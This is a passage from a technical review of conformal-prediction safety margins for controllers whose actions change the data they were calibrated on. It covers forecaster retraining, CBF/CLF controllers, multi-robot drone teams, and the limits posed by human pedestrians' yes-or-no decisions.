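| Round | Fixed forecaster: misses, collisions | Retrained forecaster: misses, collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.9%, 2.0% | 71.3%, 5.8% |
| 2 | 9.8%, 1.5% | 26.8%, 0.3% |
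| 3 | 11.9%, 2.3% | 12.3%, 0% |
| 4 | 11.0%, 1.0% | 7.1%, 0% |

With retraining, the miss rate met the target only in the last round. With the fixed forecaster, the bounds began to change again when Binny and Dixit continued past their stopping point, and they call this fixed point unstable. A contraction would have kept converging, so the contraction condition probably did not hold there. A small change between rounds is therefore weak evidence that the process has settled.

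### Controllers that react to the state

The theory for the car assumes a plan that fixes all control inputs in advance. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, extend it to feedback controllers, which choose each input from the current state. Their bound applies to the error in the controller's model of the system it controls. The bound and the controller's behaviour still affect each other, because a larger safety margin leads to different manoeuvres, which the model may predict less accurately.

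In one example, calibration makes a safe system unsafe. The state x must stay at or above zero. In the controller's model, a positive input u raises x, but in the real system it lowers x. During calibration u is always −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. In 90% of these runs, the largest model error is at most about 1.34. A controller that uses 1.34 as its margin tries to keep x safe by applying inputs of 0.84 or more while x is between 0 and 1. These inputs lower x in the real system, and every run becomes unsafe.

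A simulated robot in a maze of 17 obstacles shows a milder effect. The target coverage was 90%, and κ was 0.3.

| Method | Final margin | Model error within margin | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0 | – | 26.2% |
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrated without M | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Recalibrated with M | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Only the method with M met the coverage target, but all three margins prevented every collision. As with the quadcopters, the correction restored the guarantee without measurably improving safety.

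### Teams of robots

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) applies the same correction to robots that work together. Robots on the same mission influence each other, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore gives each type of robot one score per mission. If one of five robots is allowed to exceed its margin, the score is the second largest of their five errors. A hundred missions with five robots each count as 100 calibration runs, not 500.

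Each type has its own margin and κ, and changing one type's margin can affect the errors of all the others. The robots compute the scores and the new margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer. If no set of margins satisfies all the conditions, the robots return to the cautious margins they started with, which the theory assumes are valid.

In one simulation, three light and three heavy drones carry a load together. The margins allow for the difference between the force a drone commands and the force it produces. Cherenson and Panagou derive κ ≈ 0.106 for the light drones and 0.324 for the heavy ones from the control equations and assumed limits on these errors. They also simulate pairs of missions with identical random influences but different margins. In every pair, the score changes by less than the derived limit.

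After five rounds of 500 missions, the margin for the light drones had fallen from 1.5 N to 0.159 N, while the margin for the heavy drones had barely changed, to 1.481 N. The margins held in 99.9% and 96.1% of missions, against a target of 90%. The largest position error averaged 7.7 cm, compared with 10.5 cm without margins, though the typical error rose slightly.

This is the best support for a sensitivity bound in any of the four papers. The bound is tight enough to use, and the paired runs agree with it. But the simulator uses the same equations and error limits as the derivation, so the agreement confirms the mathematics without showing that real drones behave the same way.

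### Limits on how people react

The papers offer no such evidence for people, because none of the experiments involves a human being. The pedestrian follows a formula, the quadcopters learned to cooperate, and Binny and Dixit's vehicles all use the same kind of planner.

All these methods assume that a small change in driving causes a small change in how others move. But pedestrians also make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to cross. Someone who would cross in front of a car travelling at 20 km/h might wait if it were travelling at 21 km/h, and end up several metres from where they would have been. Because of such jumps, no useful M covers every such pedestrian.

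Binny and Dixit's condition has the same weakness. They measure a change in distribution by the average distance that runs move, and argue that the bound changes by no more than this distance. Suppose 90% of pedestrians wait exactly as forecast and 10% cross, ending up 10 m from the forecast. If one more pedestrian in 1,000 crosses, the average change is 1 cm, but the 90% bound jumps from 0 to 10 m.

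The guarantee can still hold despite some of these decisions, but with lower coverage. If a new policy changes the decision of at most 2% of pedestrians and raises everyone else's score by at most M, then C + M still covers at least 88% of runs. The engineer doesn't have to replay the same pedestrian under both policies, which only a simulator can do. The 90% bound just has to rise by at most M, and recordings of different people under slightly different policies can provide evidence of that. However, estimating κ for a smaller radius means driving with that radius before anyone has shown it to be safe. A simulator avoids this risk, but the resulting κ describes simulated pedestrians rather than real ones.

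The method depends less on κ when the radius is lowered in smaller steps. In the worked example, lowering it from 2 m to 1.2 m in one step is safe only if κ is at most 0.25. Lowering it to 1.6 m changes the radius by 0.4 m and leaves 0.6 m for the pedestrian's reaction, so the bound holds for any κ up to 1.5. An engineer who is unsure how people will react can lower the radius a little, record new runs and check how far the calibrated bound moves before lowering it again.
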